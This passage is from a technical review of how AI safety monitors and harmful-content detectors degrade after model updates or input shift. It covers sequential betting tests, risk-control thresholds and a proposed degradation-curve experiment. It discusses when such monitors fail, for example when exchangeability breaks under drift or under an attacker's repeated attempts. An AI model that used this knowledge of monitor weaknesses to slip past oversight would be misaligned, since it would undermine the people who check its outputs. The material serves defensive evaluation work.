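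If the two models' ratings have the same distribution, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. To permit small changes, Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two averages of φ. If the difference is within ε, the reduced multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

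The test with no tolerance was tried on three open chat models that had been fine-tuned to remove their safety training. It detected even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

The same test could be used to monitor a detector, with the flag (0 or 1) as the rating. Each prompt can at most double the bettor's wealth, and only prompts whose flag has changed affect it, so reaching 20 takes at least five changed flags. If an update doubles a 1% false-positive rate, getting five changed flags would take about 500 benign prompts at best. An alarm would be good evidence that the flag rate had changed, but the absence of one would not prove that the rate had stayed within a limit.

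After an input shift, the new items have no matching old items to be compared with. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) ranks each new item against a fixed reference sample and bets on the next rank, whose distribution is known exactly if nothing has changed. The sample has to stay fixed because adding shifted items to it would soon make later ones look normal.

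Such guarantees usually assume that items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely if nothing has changed. Successive messages in one conversation may not be exchangeable, and neither may an attacker's repeated attempts. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a similar failure in forecasting models that keep adapting to new data, where adapting can make successive scores more dependent on each other.

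### Risk control and old calibration data

Risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it for monitors that raise an alarm during an answer or conversation, as soon as a safety score falls below λ. Let R be the share of n safe calibration examples that raise an alarm, and ε the target. Their simpler rule picks the largest λ for which:

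nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With a 1% target, the rule allows nine false alarms in a calibration set of 1,000 examples. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter rule keeps the rate within the target for a chosen share of those sets, such as 95%. Gao's thresholds follow this stricter rule and allow four false alarms in the same 1,000 examples.

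In tests on maths problems and harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the target under both rules. Detection depended mainly on the safety score. The detection rate was close to 100% on one set of harmful answers, scored by a model trained for that task, but below 80% on conversations scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The calibration and test examples came from the same source, so these experiments don't measure performance after drift.

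The simpler rule relies on exchangeability, so a model update can break it. If 1,000 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being among the ten most suspicious is 10/1,001, just under 1%. But if the calibration scores come from the old model and an update has made every benign item look more suspicious, a new benign item is more likely to rank near the top. In the worked example with a shift of 1, it exceeds the threshold 9.2% of the time. More calibration data from before the update would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old distribution.

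Shire and Kim point out that rescoring benign prompts after the update and using them to set the threshold could satisfy the assumption again, if the prompts come from the population that the detector serves.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) measured how a change of dataset affects risk control for models that produce structured text, such as JSON. After the change, ordinary risk control missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct result for every input and withheld outputs it couldn't certify never missed the target. Where the target was achievable, this monitor released 65% to 97% of outputs.

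That monitor needs feedback even on outputs it withholds. The paper proves that if feedback covers only released outputs, no method can guarantee the target under every possible shift unless it releases nothing. Similarly, a detector that blocks answers can have a guarantee that holds under any shift only if someone keeps labelling both blocked and passed items.

### A design for a degradation curve

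All these tests need data from after the change. A degradation curve would instead relate error to distance, so a deployer could forecast the effect of a larger change from smaller ones. The following design combines the methods above with practices from the earlier cases, and is not an existing standard.

Before testing, the team writes down the distance, the error measure and the pass mark, as Duan did with the failure criteria. One workable distance for a probe is the root mean square change in its score over stored benign prompts, in units of the old standard deviation. The error measures could be the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold, with a pass mark of 2%, and the detection rate after the threshold is reset, with a maximum loss of five percentage points. The team should measure distance and error on different prompts, because otherwise the curve will partly predict error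 from the same data used to measure it.

Next, the team varies the kind of update as well as its size, using kinds such as quantization, fine-tuning on general data, fine-tuning on safety data, distillation and new releases. Each kind needs several sizes and several independent training runs. Testing more probes on the same updated model adds less evidence, because those probes tend to fail together. If 59 independent updates of one kind all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such updates would fail. If only ten are tested and all pass, that limit rises to 26%. Both limits hold only if future updates resemble the ones tested.

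The team then fits the curve on small shifts and predicts the larger ones before measuring them. In the worked example, a uniform shift of 0.5 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. A straight line through those two points predicts 5.8% at a shift of 1, but the true rate is 9.2%. If the team first converts each rate q to Φ⁻¹(q), as Baek and colleagues did with accuracies, the points lie on a straight line and the forecast is exact. Real scores are not exactly normal, so the team would have to choose the conversion using the small shifts and keep it for the large ones.

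The team should also test predictions on entire kinds of update and model families that were left out of the fitting. Garg and colleagues showed why when they fitted a line to predict a classifier's accuracy from the fall in its average confidence, using shifts among familiar subtypes of objects. On unfamiliar subtypes, the line's predictions were off by 13.3 points on average, while thresholded confidence, which involved no such fitting, was off by 10.2 points. Near-duplicates, such as the merged and unmerged adapters in Duan's benchmark, should be held out together.

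Each forecast should come with an interval, and the team should report how often the intervals contain the true error. Accurate 90% intervals should contain it for about 18 of 20 held-out updates, and for 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The team should also report the intervals' width, since very wide intervals can contain the true error even when the forecast is poor. It should report the worst single result too, since an average can hide a detector that failed badly.

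Suppose the experiment covers five kinds of update, five sizes, three training runs and four model families. That makes 300 updates, and scoring 6,400 benign prompts on each takes 1.9 million model runs. The harmful prompts need to be labeled only once, because every update is tested on the same set.

Input shift takes more work to study because each new population needs its own labelled harmful items. Input length is an exception, because a builder can pad the same labelled attacks to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, fit a curve to the detector's performance, and test the curve's prediction at a million tokens.

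### Results that would refute each property

A single update can refute the claimed ceiling if it lies within the stated distance and the detector's error on it is clearly above the ceiling. The team should confirm the result on fresh prompts, because among 300 updates a few will exceed the ceiling through sampling error alone. No matter how many updates pass, the results can only put an upper bound on how often similar updates would exceed the ceiling.

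A pattern of failures would refute the claim that degradation is predictable. The intervals might contain the true error much less often than their stated rate on held-out kinds of update or model families. The forecasts might also do no better than a simple rule, such as predicting "no change" or the average loss for that kind of update. Predicting "no change" can score well when most updates do little harm, as in Shire and Kim's test, so the team should also score forecasts separately for the updates that changed the error.

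The results could support one property and refute the other. If every update stays below a 3% false-positive rate but the forecasts can't distinguish a rise to 2.5% from no rise, the degradation is bounded for the updates tested so far, but not predictable. If the detection rate falls by half on one distilled model that is only a small distance from the reference model, that would show that degradation isn't bounded, even if the forecasts for the other four kinds of update were accurate.
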